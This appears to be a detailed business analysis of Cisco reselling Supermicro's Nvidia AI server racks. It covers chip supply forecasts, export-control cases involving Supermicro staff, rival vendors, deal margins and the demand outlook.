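In late November, the bank Nomura cut its forecast for Nvidia's 2026 output of Rubin chips by 19 percent, to 1.63 million, as EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports. Yang (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, attributes the cut to the change to a new product generation and to shortages of memory and other key parts. Some racks due at the end of 2026 may not ship until early 2027.

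The cut amounts to about 390,000 chips, enough for some 5,400 NVL72 racks. Nomura reduced its forecast for NVL72 racks only from 62,000 to 60,000, probably because that figure also includes the previous generation. If so, Cisco's first customers, who would be ordering the GB300 version, may be less affected than customers who want Vera Rubin. These are forecasts, and Yang stresses that Nomura expects late deliveries rather than a failure of the product. Nomura even raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 racks to 75,000.

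More manufacturers won't necessarily solve the shortage. ASUS plans to ship more Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026), but its racks need the same Nvidia chips.

#### Supermicro's delivery record

Supermicro has missed its delivery forecasts several times, for different reasons. In October 2025, Supermicro (2025) said it expected quarterly revenue of $5 billion, below its forecast of $6 billion to $7 billion, because upgrades to customers' designs had pushed some sales into the next quarter. In August 2026, Liang blamed short-term power, cooling and networking delays at customers' sites.

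Cisco could plausibly reduce networking delays, because a customer who orders tested switches along with the racks is less likely to have servers sitting idle without a network. But the deal does little for a customer whose power isn't ready.

By November, Supermicro had caught up on some of its delayed deployments. These accounted for about $2.3 billion of the quarter's revenue, according to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's latest call with analysts. A neocloud with customers waiting could still lose business during such a delay.

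Supermicro also warned on that call that shortages of key components, including GPUs, were still affecting delivery times. *Supermicro eyes faster cash conversion as turnaround times shrink to 74 days* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company kept a cautious sales outlook for this reason. Supermicro still raised its forecast for the year, so it evidently expects to get more parts, but not enough to meet demand. The shortages don't contradict Cisco's claim that the partnership reduces risk, but they make "de-risks" sound too strong.

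Factory space doesn't seem to be the main problem. Supermicro expected to be able to build more than 8,000 racks a month by December, up from a target of 6,000 in August. AlphaSense reports that Supermicro had also cut its "inventory and production turnaround time" from about 100 days to 74 over three quarters, and was aiming for 50. A customer's wait from order to delivery may be longer because it can also include time in a queue. Most of the work that CVIS speeds up comes after the production turnaround, which would still take about seven weeks at the 50-day target.

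Cisco hasn't said whether it has reserved any of Supermicro's output. Without a reservation, Cisco's customers would compete for racks with Supermicro's other buyers, who placed more than $60 billion of new orders between April and June 2026.

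## The export-control cases involving Supermicro staff

On 24 August 2026, the day before Cisco announced the partnership, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China. US prosecutors had already charged one of Supermicro's founders in a separate and much larger case. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant in either case.

### What the export rules forbid

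Anyone who wants to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong needs a license from the US Commerce Department. The government considers the chips too great a security risk in Chinese hands, as prosecutors explained in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the Department of Justice. The rules still apply after the first sale, so they bind dealers and customers as well as manufacturers, including those outside the United States. For example, a company in Southeast Asia can buy a server legally and then break US law by sending it on to China without a license.

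### The US case

On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging each of three people with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, was a director and senior vice president of the company at the time. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer."

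Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order Supermicro servers as if for its own use, and that many of the machines then went to China. The Justice Department says the Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often give as the value of the diverted servers. The department gives a value for diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, at least $510 million.

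The defendants allegedly used false records and non-working replicas to mislead Supermicro's compliance staff and, later, US government inspectors. Supermicro's staff recorded 2,107 servers during a check on the customer in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China.

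Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The plea does not settle whether Liaw is guilty, but Sun could become a witness against him. Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. EconoTimes wrote on 1 December that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027, so the trial may have moved again. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

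The grand jury has subpoenaed Supermicro for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has also subpoenaed the company for records about its customers. A subpoena is not an accusation, but the subpoenas show that the authorities were still gathering evidence from Supermicro months after the indictment.

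### The Taiwanese case

Prosecutors in Keelung brought the Taiwanese case over an order for 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. The buyer, a Taiwanese trading firm, had declared that it would install them in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China, and customs stopped the rest. With eight GPUs each, those 74 servers would contain 592 GPUs.

One of the nine defendants worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro, according to SecurityWeek's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend*, describes all three as former employees and says they face charges of breach of trust and forging documents. Breach of trust is an offense against the person or company whose affairs the accused was handling, so the charge is consistent with Supermicro's view of itself as a victim, though it doesn't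 show that the company supervised its staff well.

Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary required buyers of B300 servers to be approved and to promise not to pass the servers on to sanctioned parties, and it required a site inspection for orders of eight or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Prosecutors say the defendants got around these rules with forged inspection records and help from insiders.

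In early December 2026, the people and companies involved stood as follows:

| Person or company | Case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Supermicro co-founder | US | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang, former Supermicro manager | US | Charged; at large |
| Sun, outside contractor | US | Pleaded guilty; awaiting sentence |
| Nine people, including two former Supermicro employees and one former Nvidia employee | Taiwan | Indicted |
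| Supermicro and Nvidia | Both | Not defendants |

### How Supermicro and Nvidia responded

When the US charges became public, Supermicro put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw soon left the board. In a letter that month, chief executive Charles Liang wrote that Supermicro appeared to be a victim of schemes that had deceived federal authorities and its own compliance team (Supermicro, 2026).

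Supermicro responded similarly to the Taiwanese investigation. In July it said that it was cooperating, that it was not a target, and that it had suspended the employees involved (Chen, *Supermicro*, 2026). It also denied that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office (Focus Taiwan, *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe*, 2026).

On 20 August, five days before Cisco's announcement, Supermicro (2026) published the results of an investigation led by two independent directors, helped by a law firm and forensic accountants. The directors found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known about the alleged scheme. They also did not find that Supermicro had "directly sold export-controlled products to known restricted parties or locations."

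Both findings could be true even if prosecutors proved their whole case against Liaw. He had already left, so the statement about current managers doesn't cover him. The alleged scheme used an intermediary that posed as the final customer, so it wouldn't have involved direct sales to a known restricted party.

In 2024 Supermicro's auditor, EY, resigned after raising concerns about the integrity of management, according to the National Law Review. The board's investigation that year reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence of attempts to evade export controls. Gerut notes that the alleged smuggling was already under way by then, according to dates in the court records. The 2026 investigation covered the transactions in the indictment and only "a selection" of other customers, so it could also have missed something.

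Supermicro also disputes a complaint from authorities in Singapore, who are investigating a local company called Megaspeed and said in November that Supermicro had given them only "limited cooperation." Supermicro told Fortune that it had answered every request to date and that Megaspeed had never been its customer.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was working to strengthen its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Three days before the hearing,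 Nvidia had announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board.

### Are the servers themselves safe to run?

Both cases are about where servers were sent. In its release, the Justice Department doesn't allege that anyone tampered with a working server or hid anything in its firmware. The alleged shipments to China don't make the racks Supermicro sells to other customers less secure.

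If the allegations are true, insiders got around Supermicro's controls in two countries, which may still make a cautious buyer doubt its other supply-chain controls. But the cases are fairly weak evidence of sabotage, since people who divert servers for money have little reason to tamper with them, and tampering would attract attention.

A buyer who worries about tampering needs other evidence. For instance, the buyer can check the digital signature to confirm that nobody altered the firmware after the manufacturer signed it, but neither this check nor Cisco's security software can show that the manufacturer's staff were honest.

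### What a customer could lose

#### Penalties and interrupted supply

The charges in the US indictment carry prison terms of up to 20 years, but a company would face fines instead. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. For $510 million of servers, the maximum would be about $1 billion, or roughly a ninth of Supermicro's estimated server revenue in the first quarter of 2026. A fine of that size would hurt Supermicro financially, but it probably wouldn't stop the company from delivering racks or spare parts. The department would first have to hold the company itself responsible, and it has not done so.

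The department can also take away a company's right to export. Supermicro builds servers in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so a ban would most hurt customers outside the United States, who might be unable to get replacement parts as well as new racks. A ban would be an extreme step against a large American manufacturer that no prosecutor has charged.

Extra checks are a more likely cause of delay. In *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, Chen (2026) writes that Nvidia was reportedly tightening its checks on AI server sales in July because of the Supermicro investigations. Nvidia could also send more of its scarce GPUs to other server makers, but there is little sign of that so far, since Supermicro took large orders after the indictment and has begun shipping Vera Rubin racks.

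#### New rules for buyers abroad

Some customers must also follow new rules themselves. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand have needed a US license since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exemption. A sovereign cloud in Brazil would presumably need a license for Cisco's package, as it would for a competitor's Nvidia servers.

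The same rule restricts data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the limit. A neocloud that rented a whole block of 1,152 GPUs to a Chinese company would exceed it even with H100s, and Rubin GPUs are much faster.

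The rule also covers later changes of use, so a neocloud that bought its racks for European customers could still need a license before renting them to a Chinese one. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

#### Public contracts

Before the charges, Supermicro (2025) advertised that its government servers, made in California, complied with the Trade Agreements Act and could qualify under the Buy American Act. These laws mostly concern where a product comes from, so the prosecutions don't change whether a server meets them.

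US agencies can suspend or debar a contractor over its conduct, which excludes it from new federal contracts, and they can sometimes attribute an officer's misconduct to the company. Supermicro could therefore be excluded even if prosecutors never charge it, though an officer's indictment doesn't automatically exclude the company.

In the European Union, public buyers may exclude a supplier for grave professional misconduct. The supplier can respond by showing that it has cooperated with investigators and changed its staff and procedures. Supermicro's recent measures could help it show this. The issue may still arise when a public buyer purchases through Cisco, because the buyer can also ask who makes the servers.

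### Supermicro's compliance measures and Cisco's part

Supermicro says its board adopted all of its independent directors' recommendations for further improving its export compliance program. The company had carried out some by August, and the independent directors are to oversee the rest. It also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. Its announcement doesn't describe the recommendations, so a customer can't judge from it whether the changes would have caught the alleged schemes.

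Supermicro has been slow to follow such advice before. The 2024 investigation recommended replacing the chief financial officer "immediately," but *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the replacement, Mark Long, came only in October 2026. A buyer could reasonably ask which of the new recommendations are already in force.

A customer can't learn from Cisco's August release, or from Supermicro's account of its compliance program, whether Cisco examined Supermicro's export controls before signing.

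Both alleged schemes put another company between Supermicro and the final user, and selling through Cisco and its channel partners adds one or two more. If each seller assumes that another has checked the customer, a false declaration may be easier to miss. But Cisco's CVIS service could make diversion harder, since specialists who test a finished cluster can confirm that working servers are where the customer said they would be. The servers could still be moved after the test.

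## Rival offers and what the deal earns

Buyers can order Supermicro's servers without Cisco, or get the same Nvidia GPUs from Dell, HPE or Lenovo. According to NAND Research, every major infrastructure vendor now has a rack-scale Nvidia design, and the vendors differ mainly in how much of the surrounding equipment they make themselves.

| Offer | Servers | Switches | Cooling | Security software | Who handles a fault |
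|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Secure AI Factory | Supermicro | Cisco, some with Nvidia chips | Supermicro for servers, Cisco for switches | Cisco | Cisco takes the first call; each maker repairs its own parts |
| Dell AI Factory with Nvidia | Dell | Nvidia switches under Dell's brand | Dell's liquid-cooled servers | Nvidia's components and Dell's own tools | Dell, for servers, storage and racks |
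| HPE Private Cloud AI | HPE | Nvidia | HPE's liquid-cooled racks | Nvidia's components and HPE's own tools | HPE for its servers; the rest depends on the contract |
| Lenovo Hybrid AI Advantage | Lenovo | Lenovo or Nvidia | Lenovo's liquid-cooled servers | A smaller range than Cisco's | Lenovo for its servers; the rest depends on the contract |
| Supermicro direct | Supermicro | Buyer's choice | Supermicro | Buyer's choice | Supermicro for its own equipment; the buyer coordinates the rest |

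### Why the GPUs hardly separate the offers

An NVL72 rack's speed depends mostly on the GPUs, their memory and the NVLink connections between them, all of which Nvidia decides. The seller can still affect how much of that speed the owner can use. If one vendor's network leaves the GPUs waiting 5 percent more of the time than another's, a cluster of 1,152 GPUs loses the work of about 58 of them. NAND Research's comparison contains no measurements of this waiting time, so a buyer would have to ask each vendor for results on the same job.

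The GPU generation can differ too. NAND Research lists Dell's XE9812 server with the Rubin NVL72, while Cisco planned to start with the older GB300. It lists HPE Private Cloud AI with the GB200 NVL72, which is older still, but also says HPE announced a rack-scale system with Nvidia's newest GPUs earlier in 2026. A buyer comparing quotations should therefore check the model and delivery date before considering the brand.

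Dell is probably Cisco's most complete rival, since it makes servers and storage and assembles the racks. NAND Research credits Dell with "tighter vertical accountability" but notes that it lacks Cisco's switching and the security products Cisco has built around Splunk. A Dell customer could fill much of that gap by buying Cisco's security products, except the firewall on BlueField, separately.

HPE uses its own OpsRamp software for monitoring in its package. Lenovo leaves more of the choices to the buyer, which suits companies with engineers to make them.

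### Buyers with a reason to choose Cisco

Companies that already run Cisco networks have the clearest reason to choose this offer, because their staff know the tools. That familiarity saves a small buyer proportionally more than a large one. Suppose a different network would require two extra engineers at $250,000 a year each, or $2 million over four years. If owning a GPU costs $2 an hour, as assumed earlier, 64 GPUs cost about $4.5 million over those four years, and the engineers would add 45 percent to that. For 1,152 GPUs, which cost about $81 million, they would add only 2.5 percent.

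Cisco may find it harder to win customers that don't already own its equipment. CRN's *Partners Hope Cisco-Supermicro Deal Will Fill ‘Gap’ Left By Cisco UCS Server* (Burke and Kovar, 2026) cites a dealer who said that only companies that already have Cisco's UCS servers buy them. "In every other scenario," he said, customers look at Dell, HPE, Supermicro and unbranded machines. He is only one dealer and was talking about UCS, but a company with no Cisco equipment has little obvious reason to buy a Supermicro rack from Cisco.

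Neoclouds that rent GPUs to large companies are a more promising market. Cisco says that any cloud built with its infrastructure will be "enterprise-ready on day one" because it uses the same security controls as its customers and runs its network the same way. This is partly a sales pitch, since someone who rents GPUs by the hour never configures the provider's switches and may not know who made them. But a bank's security team usually reviews a cloud provider before moving confidential data there, and the review may go faster if the team already uses the same products. A neocloud that rents mostly to AI start-ups gains much less from this.

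Sovereign clouds often have to build capacity inside one country, sometimes with few local specialists. An NCP-compliant design and local dealers could help them. Sovereign clouds were already buying Cisco's networking before the deal. In November 2025, according to AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Cisco Systems Inc Earnings Call*, Cisco said it was expanding its work with G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, on large clusters with AMD's GPUs. That project shows that a sovereign cloud can use Cisco's network without buying Nvidia's GPUs.

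### Buyers who should go direct or rent

Buying directly from Supermicro is cheaper but less integrated. It suits a large neocloud that has its own network engineers and monitoring software and orders enough to negotiate the price. If it bought the servers through Cisco, such a buyer would pay for work that its staff can already do. It could also buy Cisco's switches separately and avoid any markup on the servers.

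A company that wants one supplier to be responsible for as much as possible should consider Dell first, because Cisco leaves server repairs to Supermicro.

Renting is better for short or uncertain projects. A company that needs 64 GPUs for three months would pay about $420,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier. Owning them for four years would cost $4.5 million, so the company would need almost eleven such projects in that time to justify buying, enough to keep the GPUs busy two-thirds of the time. A company with one pilot project and no clear plan for the next should rent, and it can still buy later if the work grows.

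### Who sells the servers

Cisco's August documents don't make clear who books the sale of a Supermicro rack. Cisco's release describes the systems as validated and "sold as part of" its wider range of AI infrastructure. Its Q&A says customers order them from Cisco's authorized channel partners, and ServeTheHome reports that they will go through Cisco's "enterprise sales and channel ecosystem."

These statements are compatible. Channel partners normally buy equipment from a manufacturer or distributor and resell it, so the customer's contract would usually be with the partner. It is unclear who sells the rack to the partner. Cisco could buy it from Supermicro and resell it to the partner, or the partner could buy it from Supermicro while Cisco collects a fee.

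Under US accounting rules, a company that controls the goods before passing them on reports the full price as revenue, while one that only arranges the sale reports its fee. Setting the price and taking the risk of unsold stock are signs of control.

Cisco probably resells the racks rather than referring customers to Supermicro. Its executives wrote about putting them on Cisco's price list, which suggests that Cisco sets a price, and "sold as part of" its portfolio would be an unusual description of a referral. Supermicro's responsibility for repairs is weak evidence of a referral, since resellers often leave repairs to the manufacturer. Neither company appears to have said publicly which arrangement they use.

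The customer should still ask, because the answer affects who owes a refund if a rack arrives late. One dealer told Burke and Kovar that he wanted to know how the compensation for selling a Supermicro server would compare with that for selling UCS. If Cisco's dealers earn little on the racks, they may have more reason to recommend something else.

### Two companies of similar size with very different margins

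Supermicro had sales of $19.9 billion from July to September 2026 at a gross margin of 12.7 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). That margin means it kept about $2.5 billion after paying for chips, other parts and manufacturing, but before paying for research, sales staff and taxes.

Cisco's revenue in the quarter to 24 October was $18.5 billion, slightly less than Supermicro's, but its gross margin was 63.7 percent (24/7 Wall St.'s *Cisco Q1 2027* (2026)). Its gross profit was therefore about $11.8 billion, more than four times Supermicro's. Cisco's net income, the profit after all costs, was $4.6 billion (Wheatley's *Cisco beats expectations, lifts guidance and forecasts AI infrastructure revenue to double* (2026)), compared with $1.6 billion at Supermicro.

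| | Supermicro, July–September 2026 | Cisco, quarter to 24 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $19.9 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Gross margin | 12.7% | 63.7% |
| Gross profit (calculated) | $2.5 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Net income | $1.6 billion | $4.6 billion |

Supermicro's margin is low because much of what it sells is Nvidia's work. It pays a lot for the GPUs and can't mark them up much, because competitors can buy the same ones. Cisco, by contrast, designs many of its own chips and writes its own software, which costs little to copy once finished.

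Supermicro's margin also varies a lot. It was 9.3 percent a year earlier and 17.5 percent in the quarter before. Despite the latest fall, gross profit grew from about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion because sales rose from $11.1 billion to $19.9 billion. AlphaSense reports that the latest margin, excluding certain items, was at least two percentage points above Supermicro's forecast.

Selling racks also takes a lot of cash. Supermicro made a profit in the same quarter, but its operations used $434 million of cash, and it had $8.6 billion of bank debt and convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares). A fast-growing server maker often has to pay for parts before its customers pay for the finished machines. Cisco can leave much of this burden to Supermicro, which may be one reason it chose a partner instead of building its own racks.

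Cisco's margin has also fallen, from 65.5 percent a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the fall to the larger share of AI hardware in Cisco's sales. Reselling servers would lower the margin further.

### What a $4 billion sale could earn

Suppose, for illustration, that Cisco sells $1 billion of networking together with $3 billion of Supermicro servers. Suppose also that the networking earns Cisco's overall margin of 63.7 percent and that Cisco pays Supermicro $2.85 billion for the servers. Cisco would keep $150 million on the servers, or 5 percent of their selling price.

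| | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | $1.00 billion | $637 million | 63.7% |
| Servers | $3.00 billion | $150 million | 5.0% |
| Total, if Cisco books the full server price | $4.00 billion | $787 million | 19.7% |
| Total, if Cisco books only a $150 million fee | $1.15 billion | $787 million | 68.4% |

The servers bring in three-quarters of the revenue but less than a fifth of the profit. The last two rows show why the choice of accounting treatment can mislead investors. Cisco earns the same $787 million either way, but its margin looks poor under one treatment and better than usual under the other.

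On these numbers, Supermicro earns more from the servers than Cisco does. If Supermicro makes its latest gross margin of 12.7 percent on $2.85 billion in sales, its gross profit is about $360 million.

The real networking margin could be lower than 63.7 percent, because that figure includes Cisco's software and services and the back-end switches contain chips that Cisco has to buy from Nvidia. Financing would also reduce Cisco's profit. If Cisco paid Supermicro 60 days before its customers paid it, borrowing $2.85 billion at 6 percent would cost about $28 million, nearly a fifth of what it earned on the servers.

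Cisco's gain from the deal depends on how much of the networking it would have sold anyway. If all these customers would have bought Cisco's switches anyway, the partnership adds only the $150 million on the servers. If they would otherwise have bought complete systems from Dell, with Dell's switches, it adds the full $787 million. If half would have bought Cisco's switches anyway, it adds about $470 million.

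If Cisco is concentrating on the network, as one dealer thought, the servers are mainly a way to protect switch sales, and Cisco could accept a thin markup on them. It would even have reason to sell them at no markup to a customer who was about to leave.

Investors might still dislike the effect on Cisco's overall margin. The company forecasts revenue of $74.8 billion to $75.8 billion for the fiscal year. Adding $3 billion of servers at a 5 percent margin to the midpoint of that forecast would raise total profit but lower the gross margin from 63.7 percent to about 61.5 percent, a slightly bigger drop than the one over the past year.

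Cisco's managers have a reason to prefer reselling to manufacturing. In its August results, Cisco (2026) reported its best productivity in 30 years, measured by revenue, operating margin and earnings per employee. Resold racks add revenue with few extra staff, but they lower the operating margin.

### How big the deal is for each company

Cisco chief executive Chuck Robbins now expects $9 billion of AI infrastructure revenue from hyperscalers in the fiscal year, or 12 percent of the total, according to Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges*. Sales of the Supermicro package would come on top of that, because hyperscalers aren't its intended buyers.

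A closer figure dates from November 2025, when Cisco told analysts it had a pipeline of more than $2 billion for high-performance networking across sovereign clouds, neoclouds and ordinary companies. A pipeline is a list of possible sales, many of which never happen. The figure is also a year old and excludes servers. If half of it became orders, Cisco would have $1 billion in networking orders, the amount in the example above.

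A deal of that size would help Cisco modestly. The gross profit of $787 million is about 1.6 percent of what Cisco would earn in a year at its current margin. The $2.85 billion Supermicro would receive is about 3.7 percent of its expected sales for the year.

On the day of the announcement, Supermicro's shares rose 9 percent and Cisco's rose 1 percent. Because Cisco is worth much more, the gains in dollars were similar, roughly $3 billion for Supermicro and $3.5 billion for Cisco. But a company's shares often move by 1 percent for no particular reason, so Cisco's rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the deal.

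The November results came too early to show how sales are going. Supermicro's quarter ended on 30 September, before Cisco planned to take its first order, and Cisco's quarter included at most the first 24 days of October. Neither Narcisi nor 24/7 Wall St. mentions Supermicro in reporting Cisco's results, and secwatch.observer's highlights from Supermicro's filing don't mention Cisco. These omissions aren't evidence that the partnership is failing, because there was so little time to sell anything. The next results, due in early 2027, should be more informative if either company reports the sales separately.

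### Signs that demand will last

Narcisi reports that Cisco's orders for networking products rose 28 percent from a year earlier, the ninth straight quarter of double-digit growth, and that networking revenue rose 43 percent to $11.13 billion. In August, Cisco forecast AI infrastructure revenue of $7.5 billion for the fiscal year (Kerravala, 2026, *Five takeaways from Cisco’s Q4 and what they mean for IT pros*), and three months later the forecast was 20 percent higher.

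Robbins calls this the early part of a "supercycle" lasting several years. The argument, as Kerravala explains it, is that AI agents create much more traffic inside a data center than people using ordinary software, because they constantly exchange data with databases, other programs and each other. More of this work is also moving from public clouds to companies' own sites. If that continues, it would help Cisco's package directly, since those companies are among its intended buyers.

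Some of Robbins's other reasons are less relevant here. Millward (2026) reports in *Cisco Q4 Earnings* that in August he rejected the idea that demand had peaked, pointing to security upgrades prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model and preparations for quantum computers. These should lead customers to replace office switches and wireless equipment. They are good reasons to expect Cisco to grow, but replacing this equipment doesn't require buying GPUs.

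Supermicro has also raised its sales forecast for the fiscal year. In August, it forecast $65 billion to $72 billion (Supermicro, 2026), and by November the range was $72 billion to $82 billion. Hess reports growing demand for Supermicro's data center building blocks, which combine servers with cooling and power equipment.

However, the new forecast implies that growth will pause. Supermicro expects sales of $19.5 billion to $21.5 billion for October to December. The midpoints of both ranges leave about $36.6 billion for the first half of 2027, or $18.3 billion a quarter, which is less than it reported for the latest quarter. Even the top of both ranges leaves only $20.3 billion a quarter. This is partly because the latest quarter included the delayed deployments, without which sales would have been about $17.6 billion. Parts are also still scarce, so a flat forecast doesn't necessarily mean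 that customers are losing interest.

### Signs that building could slow

Wheatley reports that investors have grown more worried about a slowdown in data center construction since the Democratic Party's sweeping victory in the US midterm elections in November. He says concern about borrowing costs is also rising because developers finance many of these projects with debt.

Higher interest rates alone may be bearable. If a neocloud borrows $100 million for a cluster of 1,152 GPUs, each extra percentage point of interest costs it $1 million a year. At $3 per GPU-hour, the cluster could bring in about $30 million a year if it were always busy. A fall in the rental price to $2.50 would reduce that by about $5 million. The bigger danger is that interest rates rise and rental prices fall together, or that lenders stop lending to new neoclouds.

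Morgan Stanley lowered its rating on Cisco's shares from "Overweight" to "Equal-Weight" on 5 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cisco's Fiscal First-Quarter Results Were Scheduled for Nov. 12* (2026). A week later, Cisco reported revenue about $400 million above analysts' expectations, and the shares barely moved. They were at about $102, down from $111 on the day of the Supermicro announcement but up 32 percent since the start of the year.

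Cisco warns about depending on a few very large customers. If one hyperscaler postponed a project, Cisco could fall noticeably short of the $9 billion forecast. The delay wouldn't directly reduce sales of the Supermicro package, and it might free some scarce memory and GPUs for smaller buyers.

Strong demand is better supported than a slowdown, because the evidence for it is orders and revenue, while the worries are mostly about what politicians and lenders might do. But much of that demand comes from hyperscalers. Among the package's intended buyers, neoclouds are the most exposed to expensive debt. Large companies can often pay from their own cash, and governments may keep funding sovereign clouds for political reasons even if the commercial case weakens.

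A modest fall in demand might not reduce Supermicro's sales at first, since it has more orders than it can fill, but waiting customers would get their racks sooner. Cisco could then lose one of its selling points, because dealers who turned to Supermicro when UCS servers were late would have less need for a second source.
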